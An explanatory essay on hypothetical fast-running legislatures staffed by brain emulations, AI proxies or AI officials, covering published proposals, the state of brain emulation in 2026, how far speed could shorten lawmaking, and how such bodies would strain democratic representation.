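# Fast-Running Legislatures and Councils of Emulated Humans or AI Officials

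## What is a fast-running deliberative body, and who has proposed one?

A fast-running deliberative body, or fast body for short, is a legislature, council or assembly whose members think many times faster than the citizens it governs. For example, a country might entrust its lawmaking to a council of 100 emulated legislators, which are computer models of the brains of 100 elected people. Each model argues and votes as the original would, but runs at a thousand times human speed. If the council meets from 9:00 a.m. to 5:45 p.m., about a year passes for its members, which is long enough to draft a budget, debate it, reject it and draft another.

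Nobody can build such a council today. The idea interests people who expect that minds on computers will one day do much of the world's business at speeds like these, so that a human parliament would always be legislating for a situation that had already passed. A fast legislature could keep up with those minds, but its citizens could not follow what it did. Whether such a body can govern democratically is an open question, and few people have written about it directly.

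### Terms

An emulation is a working computer model of a particular human brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation can use any method to give the same outputs as the thing it models, while an emulation gives them by reproducing the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the diarist's style and repeat their opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain of the person who wrote it. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters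 for lawmaking because legislatures spend much of their time on questions that nobody has yet put to the voters.

An AI proxy is an AI system that takes part in a collective decision on behalf of a particular person. By the diary test, it is at best a simulation of that person, and it may be only a general-purpose language model with a page or two of notes on the person's views. An AI official fills a public post and, like a judge or a tax inspector, does not represent a particular person.

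Two quantities describe the speed of a fast mind. The speed-up factor, written *s*, is the number of units of time the mind experiences for each unit of calendar time. Subjective time is time as the mind experiences it:

subjective time = *s* × calendar time

The economist Robin Hanson, whose book about a society of emulations supplies much of the vocabulary, calls emulations "ems" and calls one that runs at *s* = 1,000 a "kilo-em". The members of the imaginary council are kilo-ems, so they get through a year (8,760 hours) in 8.76 hours of ordinary time.

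An emulation or AI system is stored in computer memory, so its operator can keep a saved state, which is a copy from one moment that can be used to restart it. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes. For the council, that means about three saves a second, and about 105,000 saved states per member by evening. An operator can also load a saved state onto a second machine, which creates two legislators with the same memories and habits of mind, who begin to differ from that moment on. No parliament has had to deal with either possibility. An operator could return a member to her state at breakfast, or turn a minority of 40 against 60 into a majority of 80 by copying each of the 40 once.

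The word legitimacy has two senses. In the first, which philosophers debate, a government is legitimate if it has the right to rule, so that citizens have some duty to obey its laws and it may fairly use force against those who refuse. In the second, which sociologists measure, a government is legitimate if people believe it has this right. A government can be legitimate in either sense without the other. If a survey found that 90 percent of citizens trusted the emulated council, it would show that the council was legitimate in the second sense, but not whether citizens ought to trust it, particularly if they did so because they had no way of finding out what it was doing. Democratic legitimacy, in the sense of a right, also requires that the right to rule come from the people themselves, each counting equally.

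### Three designs and their proposers

The proposals differ most on who the members would be: emulations of elected humans, one AI proxy for each citizen, or AI officials who represent no one in particular. None is close to a draft constitution, since the most detailed is a forecast and the most direct is six sentences long.

A council of emulated politicians stays closest to existing practice. Voters choose a person by her record and promises, as they do now, and an emulation of her takes the seat. The main attraction is that the council's members would have recognisably human fears and loyalties. A drawback is that the candidate would have to die before taking office, unless someone finds a way to scan a brain without destroying it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how researchers map a brain's full wiring: they fix the tissue chemically, remove the brain and cut it into sections often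 only tens of nanometres thick. Hanson also expects the first human scans to be destructive.

Hanson gives the fullest account of politics among emulations, which he offers as a prediction, not a recommendation. He assumes that emulations are cheap to make and works out the consequences using standard economics, physics and social science. He argues that strong central rulers become more feasible because leaders can run faster than their subjects, fill positions of trust with short-lived copies and reassure wary citizens through a sealed-off consultation he calls a "safe". He thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly and that votes weighted by speed might be feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. Under speed weighting, an ordinary human's vote would have a thousandth of the weight of a vote by a kilo-em, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, so the scheme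 would do little to keep slow citizens in charge.

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what would be left of the principle of one person, one vote if one person could become a thousand by copying. He listed features that people commonly claim for democracy, such as fairness, stability and peaceful competition between ideas, and asked which of them could survive among emulations and which should. He invited suggestions but offered no design of his own. The replies included splitting one vote among all of a person's copies, making new copies wait to vote until they had grown apart from the original, and building a composite representative from memories contributed by each citizen, so that a leader who had never been poor might remember what it was like.

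Giving every citizen an AI proxy removes the need to elect representatives. A country of 50 million adults has an assembly of 50 million members. A proxy can take a separate position on each question, so citizens don't have to accept a party's whole programme to get the two policies they care about.

In the LessWrong post *Constituency-sized AI congress?*, Helm-Burger (2024) proposed giving each member of a constituency a personal debate agent trained on his or her preferences and values. The agents would argue at superhuman speed in search of compromises that suit everybody, and after a set period the constituency would vote on the results. He added that he had neither researched the idea nor thought about it for long. It is the only one of these proposals in which a large assembly of fast representatives drafts measures and the public then decides on them at ordinary human speed.

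One commenter on the post noted that people want incompatible things, such as cheap housing everywhere and no building near their own homes. A person's proxy would have to trade these wishes against each other in negotiations so complex that the person would struggle to audit them. Helm-Burger agreed, and replied that people could instruct their agents to be blunter and less strategic. That would make auditing easier, but less strategic proxies would presumably get worse deals, and everyone would have a reason to drop the restriction if others did. Another commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, objected that democracy at its best involves citizens learning things and changing their minds. If proxies do all the arguing, the people they represent may know no more at the final vote than they did at the start.

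AI officials don't need to be modelled on any citizen. They could draft bills, inspect ministries or sit on a council, and their authority would have to come from whoever appointed them, the rules they worked under, or the quality of their work. There is a plan to surround human legislators with such officials, but no elaborate plan for a whole legislature of them exists alongside Hanson's forecast and Helm-Burger's sketch.

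In *Liberty by Design*, a short book on government in an age of automation, Fisher (2025) worries that AI will strengthen the executive branch far more than the legislature. In the chapter *Rapid fire governance*, he proposes that members of the United States Congress have AI systems as strong as the executive's, with as much computing power in total, and that automated inspectors working for Congress see everything the executive's AI agents do. Congress could also quickly cut off funding for the executive's computing, because at AI speeds a month's delay might allow the equivalent of years of abuse. Fisher offers these ideas for debate, warns that some of the ideas in the chapter are bad, and keeps humans in charge throughout. Congress would therefore still deliberate at human speed, with help from fast AI systems, which is a more modest proposal than a fast-running legislature and much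 easier to reconcile with existing constitutions.

Some philosophers would oppose even a chamber of proxies. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, set out six values that democratic institutions serve and ask how various uses of large language models would affect them. They conclude that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions because these models cannot, even in principle, serve some of the functions of democracy. They are more open to the use of language models in informal public discussion. If they are right, making the proxies faster or more accurate would not remove the objection.

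Two further proposals use simulated deliberation to work out what people value rather than to make laws. Like the others, they rely on a long discussion that takes little or no calendar time. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes a precise way to give an AI system a goal without writing down human values directly. It defines the goal as whatever a person would conclude after deliberating for a very long time under ideal, hypothetical conditions. Christiano did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and claimed only that it was the first exact specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. It is the most mathematical of these proposals and the least political, with no constituents or elections. Christiano later came to prefer a goal that depends on what real people conclude in the real world, given safety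 and enough time, although this gives up the speed of simulated deliberation.

Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, is much more practical. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wanted to settle the countless small questions of value that arise when a chatbot decides what it may say. His model was the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. He would proceed in four steps:

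1. Collect questions of value, beginning with awkward requests to chatbots.
2. Pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with AI assistance, and record both the discussions and a page or two from each participant about the experiences behind his or her views.
3. Train a language model to imitate the participants, given those descriptions.
4. For each new question, let many copies of the model, each with a different background, debate it, and combine their views by compromise or by vote.

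A real mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. Leike expected a simulated one to take hours or minutes, and he estimated that a dollar at 2023 prices would pay for a debate that would take humans dozens of hours. He insisted that it should approximate human decisions cheaply but never replace them, and that important decisions should always involve people. He also named two defects that any fast body would share. The first is that most people would not take part and would have to rely on technology they do not understand. The second is that there would be nobody to blame when a decision went wrong, because no person had made it.

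### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Emulated legislators are still hypothetical, and the best current work is far from producing one. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, ran a software replica of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses (the junctions between neurons), inside a simulated body. The body walked, turned and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the model lacks plasticity, the capacity of a nervous system to change with experience, so it cannot form the memories a legislator would need to follow a speech.

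A better map arrived in September. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes how an international team traced the full wiring diagram, or connectome, of a male fly's central nervous system. It has 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The map includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the body, which makes it easier to attach a simulated brain to a virtual fly. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games and trading cryptocurrency, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that "we have not uploaded flies." He examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and judged that most of them do not simulate every step from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had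 learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

He explains that a connectome of any brain records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how each neuron behaves electrically. Modellers have to guess these things or fit them to data. A fly model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 gave every neuron identical properties and scaled every connection by one constant, which they found by trial and error. Even this crude model produced simple behaviour, which suggests that a fly's wiring determines much of what it does. But Mineault also notes that fly brains differ little from one another, whereas much of the mammalian cortex's function comes from learning. A politician's convictions are presumably learned, so a wiring diagram alone would be a poor guide to them.

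Progress on brain emulation is more limited for larger brains. Researchers have imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish finely enough to see the synapses, and by September 2025 they were correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons. In mice, they can observe the activity of about a million cortical neurons at once. Engineers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, but with simplified biology and without the wiring of any actual person. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded every spike (the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals) from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. The announcement of their survey, *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, calls it plausible that researchers will overcome this limit in the coming years for animals with fewer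 than a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The shortage is partly due to cost. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The paper projects a fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030 and sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. A human connectome would provide the wiring diagram of one legislator's brain, but not the missing information about how her neurons behave. Schons, in Asimov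 Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, and that mice and humans will take an enormous investment.

AI proxies need none of this. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* points out that a language model can reproduce some aspects of human behaviour without sharing the brain's architecture. That is enough to build a proxy, though perhaps not a faithful one. People already use such models to state opinions, deliberate and vote on behalf of particular individuals, mostly in experiments, and a few AI systems have received official titles. Hanson assumed in 2016 that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, but these AI systems have come first. Anyone who set up a fast body in the next few years would have to fill it with AI proxies or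 AI officials.

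## How much faster could such a body work, and how far behind would citizens fall?

The case for a fast legislature starts from the idea that fast minds would make more happen in each calendar year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that social processes and technological progress cause most wars and major shifts of power, and that faster thinking would speed up both of these causes. If wars and upheavals became proportionally more frequent, an ordinary person would live through a lot of turmoil in a single year.

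In a thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), the events of the century after 1925 happen in ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within a day, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

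Acceleration is a problem because technology could speed up while human thinking and official timetables did not. If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the uneven case to a century of normal length in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Members of a fast council would regain the lost thinking time. In the compressed missile crisis, members running at a thousand times human speed would experience the President's 20 minutes as about two weeks, although they would still have to wait for Khrushchev's replies.

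None of these authors proposes a fast legislature. Finnveden and colleagues infer that human rulers who wanted to stay safe and in power might have to make their institutions far more stable. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare early, for example by designing laws on digital minds before anyone needs them. How much a fast legislature would add depends on how much of the world speeds up. Armies would still need ammunition and new drugs would still need trials, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to advance faster than fields that depend on slow experiments.

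Hanson argues that fast minds alone would do little for economic growth. He still expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks, mostly because factories could produce workers as quickly as machines. A human parliament would struggle to keep up with that growth. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *How Long Is the EU Legislative Process?* (2025), the European Union took an average of 25 months to pass a financial services law under the 2019–24 Commission. An economy that doubled every month would double 25 times in that period.

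### What faster thinking would shorten

Legislators who thought faster would read, debate, draft and bargain faster. But lawmaking also involves a lot of waiting while officials collect evidence, citizens and firms send in comments, and pilot schemes run for a season. After a law passes, people need time to change what they do. A legislator who thinks a thousand times faster than a human would wait almost 17 subjective hours for a human witness to give a one-minute answer. If she sent an inspector on a one-hour flight to look at a dam, she would wait six subjective weeks for the plane to land. Slowing herself down would shorten her subjective wait but not the flight, and Hanson thinks emulations could change speed by changing hardware.

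A short formula gives the overall effect. Suppose a law takes time *T* from the first proposal to full effect, and a share *p* of that time goes on work that fast thinking can shorten. At speed-up factor *s*, that work takes *pT/s*. The rest takes (1 − *p*)*T*, as before. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Some values are:

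| Share that can speed up | *s* = 10 | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| *p* = 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If *p* is the share of a human legislature's working time that faster members can shorten, a fast council can never make laws more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast as a human one, whatever speed its members run at. With *p* = 0.6, a council running at a thousand times human speed makes laws about 2.5 times as fast, and one running at ten times human speed makes them about 2.2 times as fast. Extreme speed helps much more than moderate speed only when nearly all of the work can be sped up.

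The EU's regulation of crypto-assets gives a rough idea of *p* for a real law. By Clifford Chance's timeline, it took at least 30 months to prepare, 33 months to pass and 18 months to implement, followed by an 18-month transition, for a total of a little over eight years. If a body working a thousand times faster had replaced only the lawmakers, the 33 months would have shrunk to about a day. In that case *p* is one third, and the whole process would have been 1.5 times as fast. If fast officials had also done the preparation, it would have been 2.7 times as fast. Speeding up implementation too, with the transition still taking 18 months, raises the figure to about 5.5. This is generous, because European regulators spent part of the implementation period consulting on technical standards, and the preparation also included public consultations.

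Other institutions in the process can also slow a fast chamber down. Karow (2018), in *Das beschleunigte Parlament*, analysed 3,622 German federal laws from 1990 to 2017. On average, they took 175 days from introduction to promulgation: 20 days until the first debate, 77 more until the Bundestag (the elected chamber) passed them, and 78 for the Bundesrat (the chamber of state governments), the responsible minister and the president to complete the process. A fast Bundestag working with a human Bundesrat and president would save at most the 77 days, making the whole process less than 1.8 times as fast. A country that wanted a larger speedup would have to make the other institutions faster or remove them from the process.

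These calculations treat all the time a bill spends in a legislature as thinking time, which is doubtful because formal debate takes up very little of it. In the last parliament, the second reading (the first main debate) of government bills averaged three hours, according to PoliticsHome, a British political news site. The assisted dying bill spent an unusually long 88 hours in committee, which a committee running a thousand times faster would finish in a little over five minutes. The UK Parliament's record of another bill lists business on only ten of the 505 days between its first reading in October 2024 and Royal Assent in March 2026.

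Some of the waiting between a bill's stages gives members time to read and think. A chamber running at a thousand times human speed would get through the usual two-week gap before a British bill's second reading in 20 minutes. But human legislators can also work much faster than they usually do. The UK Parliament took one bill from first reading to Royal Assent in two weeks in March 2026. The EU passed a pandemic measure on bank rules in two months, about a twelfth of its usual time for financial laws, and Karow notes that Germany can pass a law in three days. Germany's average time to pass a law also fell from 266 days in 1972–76 to 137 days in 2013–17.

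Deadlines seem to matter at least as much as thinking speed. The Pew Research Center found that 151 of the 344 laws of the 116th United States Congress, or 44 percent, passed in the last two months of its two-year term. EU lawmakers rushed through many financial proposals before the 2024 elections. If politicians hold out for a better deal until a deadline forces them to settle, fast-running ones may just spend more subjective years holding out.

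A fast body would still differ most from a human legislature with AI assistants in bargaining. In April 2025 the ruler of Dubai announced that the United Arab Emirates would use AI to issue laws up to 70 percent faster. The essay *AI-Generated Law* (2025) objects that "drafting is rarely the bottleneck", and that people take much longer to amend a text, trade favours and agree. The formula supports this objection. If the plan means cutting the total time by 70 percent, AI would have to speed up work that now takes at least 70 percent of that time, and drafting is unlikely to take that much.

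Disagreement seems to slow lawmaking. In the 2019–24 parliamentary term, EU laws took an average of 17 months when the institutions agreed at first reading and 39 months when they needed a second, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission held 973 three-way meetings in that term, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025). If each meeting lasted three hours, negotiators running a thousand times faster than humans could hold them all consecutively in under three hours. They could do so only if the governments and parties they answered to were fast as well, because a negotiator who needed instructions from a human minister would spend most of her subjective time waiting for them.

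A stronger argument for speed may be that it would improve hurried laws. The Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, an explainer by a British think tank, warns that rushing a bill leaves less time to scrutinise it and makes legal errors and unintended consequences more likely. Time is short even in normal procedures. Mehr Demokratie's *Empfehlungen zur Verbesserung der Gesetzgebungsverfahren* (2025), a set of recommendations from a German campaign group, finds that in 87 percent of German procedures at most two days pass between the committee's recommendation and the final debate. In two days, a member running a thousand times faster than a human would have more than five subjective years to read the recommendation. A fast body could pass an emergency law in a day and still give its members over two subjective years to look for mistakes, but the public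 would have only one day to do so.

Consultation is the hardest step to fit in. German associations get an average of 15.4 working days to comment on a bill, according to Mehr Demokratie (2024), which says such short deadlines overwhelm them and lead some to submit shortened comments or none. To members running a thousand times faster than humans, those three weeks would feel like nearly sixty years, and the time between elections would feel like thousands of years.

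This gives members an incentive to leave the public out. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the gain at *s* = 1,000 from about 10 to 91, so cutting the last few slow steps increases the gain far more than making everything else even faster. Many of those slow steps involve citizens, and members who cared mainly about pace would be tempted to drop the steps or replace them with simulated consultations of the kind that Leike proposed for chatbots.

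A fast body could partly get around this by doing the slow work in advance. It could debate hundreds of possible crises before they happened, consult the public on the most likely ones at human speed, and keep the resulting bills ready. That would help in a foreseeable emergency such as a bank run, but much less in one involving a weapon that nobody had thought of.

### Hardware and distance

Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to at least a million times faster. A council of 100 members running at a thousand times human speed would therefore cost as much to run as 100,000 members at human speed, and a country with that budget would have to choose between a fast assembly and a huge one. But an hour of subjective time costs about the same at any speed, so a country that wanted only one subjective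 year of deliberation could rent the fast machines for a working day.

Distance is a harder limit to get around because spending more can't make signals travel faster than light. Hanson reckons that emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals between them take less time than their reactions, and that thousandfold emulations must therefore be within 15 kilometres of each other. A reaction time of a tenth of a second gives the same answer, since at *s* = 1,000 it becomes a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light can travel 15 kilometres and back. The limit shrinks as speed rises, from 1,500 kilometres for a tenfold body to 15 metres for a millionfold one.

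Electronic markets already face a similar problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* pointed out that trading machines can't usefully communicate with equally fast machines more than a few kilometres away, because conditions at one end change too quickly. A legislature running at a thousand times human speed would probably have to sit in a single city, perhaps even one building, so anyone who wanted to seize or destroy it would know where to find it.

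Members could still write to each other from further away. Light takes at least 0.13 seconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth and return, which a thousandfold member would experience as a little over two minutes. That is too slow for a debate but fast enough for exchanging amendments. At a million times human speed, the same delay would feel like about a day and a half. Keith Henson, whom Hanson quotes in *Henson On Ems*, asked how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks into smaller units, and thought poor communications were part of the reason the Roman Empire broke up. His worry would apply more to a millionfold government spread around the world than to a thousandfold one.

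### The reading gap

A fast body would produce an enormous amount of debate, even if it finished few more laws than an ordinary one. If one member speaks at a time, at 150 words a minute for eight subjective hours a day, the body produces 72,000 words per subjective day. At *s* = 1,000, it goes through a thousand such days every calendar day, which adds 72 million words to its record.

A citizen who reads 240 words a minute for an hour a day covers 14,400 words daily. She would need 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to read one day's debate. If the members talked around the clock, she would get through about the first hour and 45 minutes of that debate in a year.

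In general, a citizen would need 5*s* days to read each day of debate, so even a full-time chamber at human speed would produce five days of reading per day. Real parliaments debate for fewer hours than that. The German Bundestag's official record of plenary sittings, *Plenarsitzungsstatistik*, gives yearly averages between 437 and 530 hours for eight electoral terms. The fast chamber would debate for 8,000 subjective hours per calendar day, as much as the full Bundestag does in 15 to 18 years.

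Few citizens read parliamentary debates today, but democracies survive because citizens can rely on journalists, opposition parties and campaign groups to read the important parts and warn them about problems. At human speed, a professional who read for eight hours a day could cover everything said in the imaginary chamber and have time left over. If the chamber ran a thousand times faster, she would need 625 days to read one day's debate, so the people citizens rely on to follow politics for them could no longer keep up either.

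Having more readers would help to some extent. A group of 5,000 volunteers reading for an hour each, or 625 full-time staff, could read a day's debate within a day. But each volunteer would see only 96 minutes of the 8,000 hours of speech, and nobody in the group would know how the whole argument went. One volunteer might read a promise that a member made in the second subjective month, while another read the vote in which she broke it two years later, and neither would have a reason to contact the other.

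Even without emulations, an assembly of AI proxies could leave its citizens far behind at speeds that commercial language models already reach. A model that writes 100 tokens (word fragments) a second produces about 75 English words a second, or 30 times the pace of a human speaker. Running all day, it would write nearly 6.5 million words, which would take the hour-a-day reader 450 days to read. Twelve such models would produce more words than the thousandfold chamber. A thirtyfold speed would also capture most of the gain in lawmaking. With *p* = 0.9, a thirtyfold body would work 7.7 times as fast as a human one, compared with 9.9 times for a thousandfold body.

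The laws themselves might stay readable. The 46 financial acts that the EU adopted under the 2019–24 Commission averaged 45 pages, by Clifford Chance's count. At 500 words a page, the same citizen could read one in about an hour and a half, and all of them in 72 daily sessions. If a fast body's laws were no longer and no more numerous than these, she could know what it had decided, but she would need a summary to learn why. A one-hour summary of a day's debate would keep one word in 5,000, and she would have to trust whoever wrote it unless somebody checked samples of it against the full record.

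## Can a member who lives for centuries between elections still represent the voters?

Voters who cannot follow a debate can elect a representative to follow it for them. This works only if the representative hears from them and has a reason to listen, and both depend on events that happen at human speed, such as elections, letters and public meetings. At *s* = 1,000, a four-year term lasts 4,000 subjective years. If the law instead gave members four subjective years, the term would end after 35 hours, and voters would face 250 general elections a year.

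| *s* | A four-year term feels like | Four subjective years take | While voters sleep for eight hours, members live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 years | 146 days | 3 days |
| 30 | 120 years | 49 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 4,000 years | 35 hours | 11 months |
| 1,000,000 | 4 million years | 2 minutes | 900 years |

Tenfold speed looks manageable. A member would experience a four-year term as 40 years, which is like a judge's life tenure, and voters could probably put up with an election every five months instead. At a thousandfold, no interval between elections suits both the member and the voters. Hanson also expects minds to grow inflexible with experience and to become uncompetitive with younger ones within a few subjective centuries. If that takes 300 subjective years, a thousandfold member is past her best less than four months after the election. Someone else would probably hold the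 seat by the next election, and would have to answer for laws a predecessor passed.

The chamber could avoid this by running in bursts. If it ran for 8.76 hours once a year and was paused the rest of the time, its members would live one subjective year per calendar year. A four-year term would feel like four years, and citizens would have twelve months to study each session's work. But a chamber that was paused for 364 days a year could hardly keep up with a fast-moving world, which was the main reason for wanting a fast chamber.

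### Instructions that arrive too late

Theorists traditionally contrast the delegate, who follows her constituents' instructions, with the trustee, who follows her own judgment. Burke made the classic case for trustees in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774, after the city's other member of Parliament had supported binding instructions. He argued that lawmaking is a matter of reason and judgment, and that instructions settle a question before anyone has discussed it. They also leave the decision to people who may be 300 miles from those who hear the arguments.

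In a fast body, time would separate members from their constituents. Suppose that in Burke's day a letter to a constituent and the reply took a week. For a member running at a thousand times human speed to wait no longer than that, a constituent would have to reply within ten minutes, at any hour. A monthly opinion poll would reach the chamber once every 83 subjective years. An hourly poll would reach it every six subjective weeks, which is often enough, but the respondents would have heard nothing of the last six weeks of debate. Rymon (2025), in *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, expects real-time readings of public opinion to leave representatives less room to interpret what the public wants. That seems plausible for human representatives, but a fast one could fairly object that the public had not yet heard of the question.

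Voters could leave standing instructions instead, for example never to raise the pension age above 67. This would work for yes-or-no questions they could foresee. It would work less well in bargaining, where the best deal on offer might be a pension age of 68 with early retirement for manual workers. A broader instruction, such as to favour whatever leaves the poorest tenth of the population best off, would cover that deal and almost any other. But the member would have to work out what it implied each time, as a trustee does, so voters would have to leave more to her judgment the longer they wanted an instruction to last.

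An AI proxy could fill in the details of what a voter wants. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes a proxy for every citizen, trained to reflect the citizen's political views, ethical intuitions and preferences about public spending. The proxies would read and vote on every bill, and each owner would decide how much freedom to allow and when to step in. A proxy running at the chamber's speed could instruct a member every subjective day, or replace the member, without the delay of consulting the voter. But the owner would still be too slow to step in, because the chamber could get through six weeks of work during the owner's one-hour lunch.

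The proxy's output would not be an instruction in the ordinary sense either. A citizen who has not heard of a question has no view on it yet, so a proxy can only predict the view she would form. Researchers can measure how well today's systems do this, but even a perfect prediction is not a decision. A secretary who always knows what her employer would sign still needs permission to sign it. Citizens might give such permission in advance, and Lavi compares a proxy to a hired lawyer. But a client can dismiss a lawyer halfway through a case, while the owner of a fast proxy would usually realize only after the vote that she wanted to dismiss it.

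Lavi also worries that proxies would get most of their information from digital media, so someone could manipulate many of them quickly. Running the proxies faster increases this danger, because a false story that fooled them in the morning could shape a subjective year of legislation before any human noticed it that evening.

The trustee model seems to fit better because a trustee doesn't need instructions, though Burke still expected a member to listen to his constituents. He wanted the "closest correspondence" with them and said their wishes should carry great weight. A member running a thousand times faster than her constituents could study every letter they had ever sent, but if she explained why she disagreed with one, she might wait years of her own time for an answer.

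Bristol's voters could also remove their trustee, and in effect they did. According to an editor's note to Burke's speech, he had caused so much discontent by 1780 that he could not win, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. The voters had waited nearly six years, during which a Burke running a thousand times faster would have experienced nearly 6,000 years in office.

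Burke could leave so much to a member's judgment partly because he thought members represented interests. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, explains that he saw these interests as objective, few, broad and fairly fixed, such as the trading interest or the agricultural interest. On this view Birmingham, which elected no members, still had "virtual" representation through Bristol's members, because both cities depended on trade. If interests were like that, a member could learn them once and serve them for 4,000 years.

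This is partly right, because a subjective decade in the chamber takes less than four days, and few voters change their politics in that time. But the questions before the chamber would change. A trading city's member could not tell from the city's general interest in trade whether it would gain from giving emulated workers the right to strike, and the city's residents might well disagree about it.

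The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argued in 2009 that the contrast between trustees and delegates mixes up three separate matters. These are whether a representative aims at the good of the whole country or only of her constituents, whether she relies on her own judgment or theirs, and how much she responds to the threat of losing office. Speed has no direct effect on whose good she pursues. A member for Bristol who runs a thousand times faster than her voters could spend 4,000 subjective years between elections winning favours for Bristol. But she would have to rely on her own judgment, and such a distant election would give her little to fear. Speed therefore makes a member independent without giving her the national outlook that Burke expected independent members to have.

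### Who can answer back

*The Representative Claim* (Saward 2006) quotes Pitkin's definition of representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Pitkin distinguished this from two formal matters, authorization (the process by which a representative gets her position) and accountability (voters' means of punishing her). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* notes that neither gives a standard for judging how well a representative behaves. Because voters elected her fairly and could remove her in four years, a fast member could meet both conditions on paper, and only the requirement of responsiveness identifies what is wrong with her position.

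*Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, uses almost the same definition but adds that representation is a feature of a whole system, so no single member has to achieve it alone. This would help a fast body somewhat, because one member could specialise in hearing from farmers and another from nurses, and they could share what they learned. But all the members would be running equally fast relative to the public, so the chamber would hear back from voters no sooner than any single member would.

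Saward thinks Pitkin took too much for granted about the people being represented. He argues that politicians make claims about what a constituency is like and why they are the right people to speak for it, rather than finding one with ready-made interests and serving it. Whether these claims succeed depends on how the audience receives them. In the 2005 British general election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, but Saward thinks much of the audience didn't accept that portrayal. Voters can always "read back" such a claim and question the politician's right to tell them what they want.

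In a fast legislature, constituents would be too late to dispute what a member says on their behalf. If a member running a thousand times faster than humans told the chamber on Monday morning that her constituents would accept a new tax, their denial on Thursday would arrive about eight subjective years later, by which time other laws might depend on that tax. Saward warns that claims to represent people can silence them, by taking over their voice or by making their absence seem normal. He also points out that a group portrayed in this way may come to see itself as a group and organise against the portrayal. Citizens living at normal speed could still do that, but they would be protesting decisions that members regarded as belonging to another era.

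AI proxies raise a similar but less obvious problem. When a proxy tells the chamber that its owner would accept a compromise, it is portraying her to others, and she isn't there to dispute it. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, which amends Saward's theory, distinguishes portraying people as being a certain way from acting as their representative, and keeps Pitkin's requirement that representatives be responsive. A proxy could portray its owner accurately and still fail to represent her if she had no chance to correct it.

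### Choosing well instead of threatening

Voters can get what they want from a representative by threatening to remove her or by choosing someone who already wants the same things. Running the representative faster weakens these two methods to different degrees. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, calls the second method the selection model and argues that political science has paid too much attention to threats.

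In 2003 she named two forms of representation that rely largely on the next election. In one, promissory representation, candidates make promises and voters punish those who break them. A chamber that made laws ten times as fast as a human one could carry out a four-year programme in about five months, and would have no promises left to keep for the remaining three and a half years of the term.

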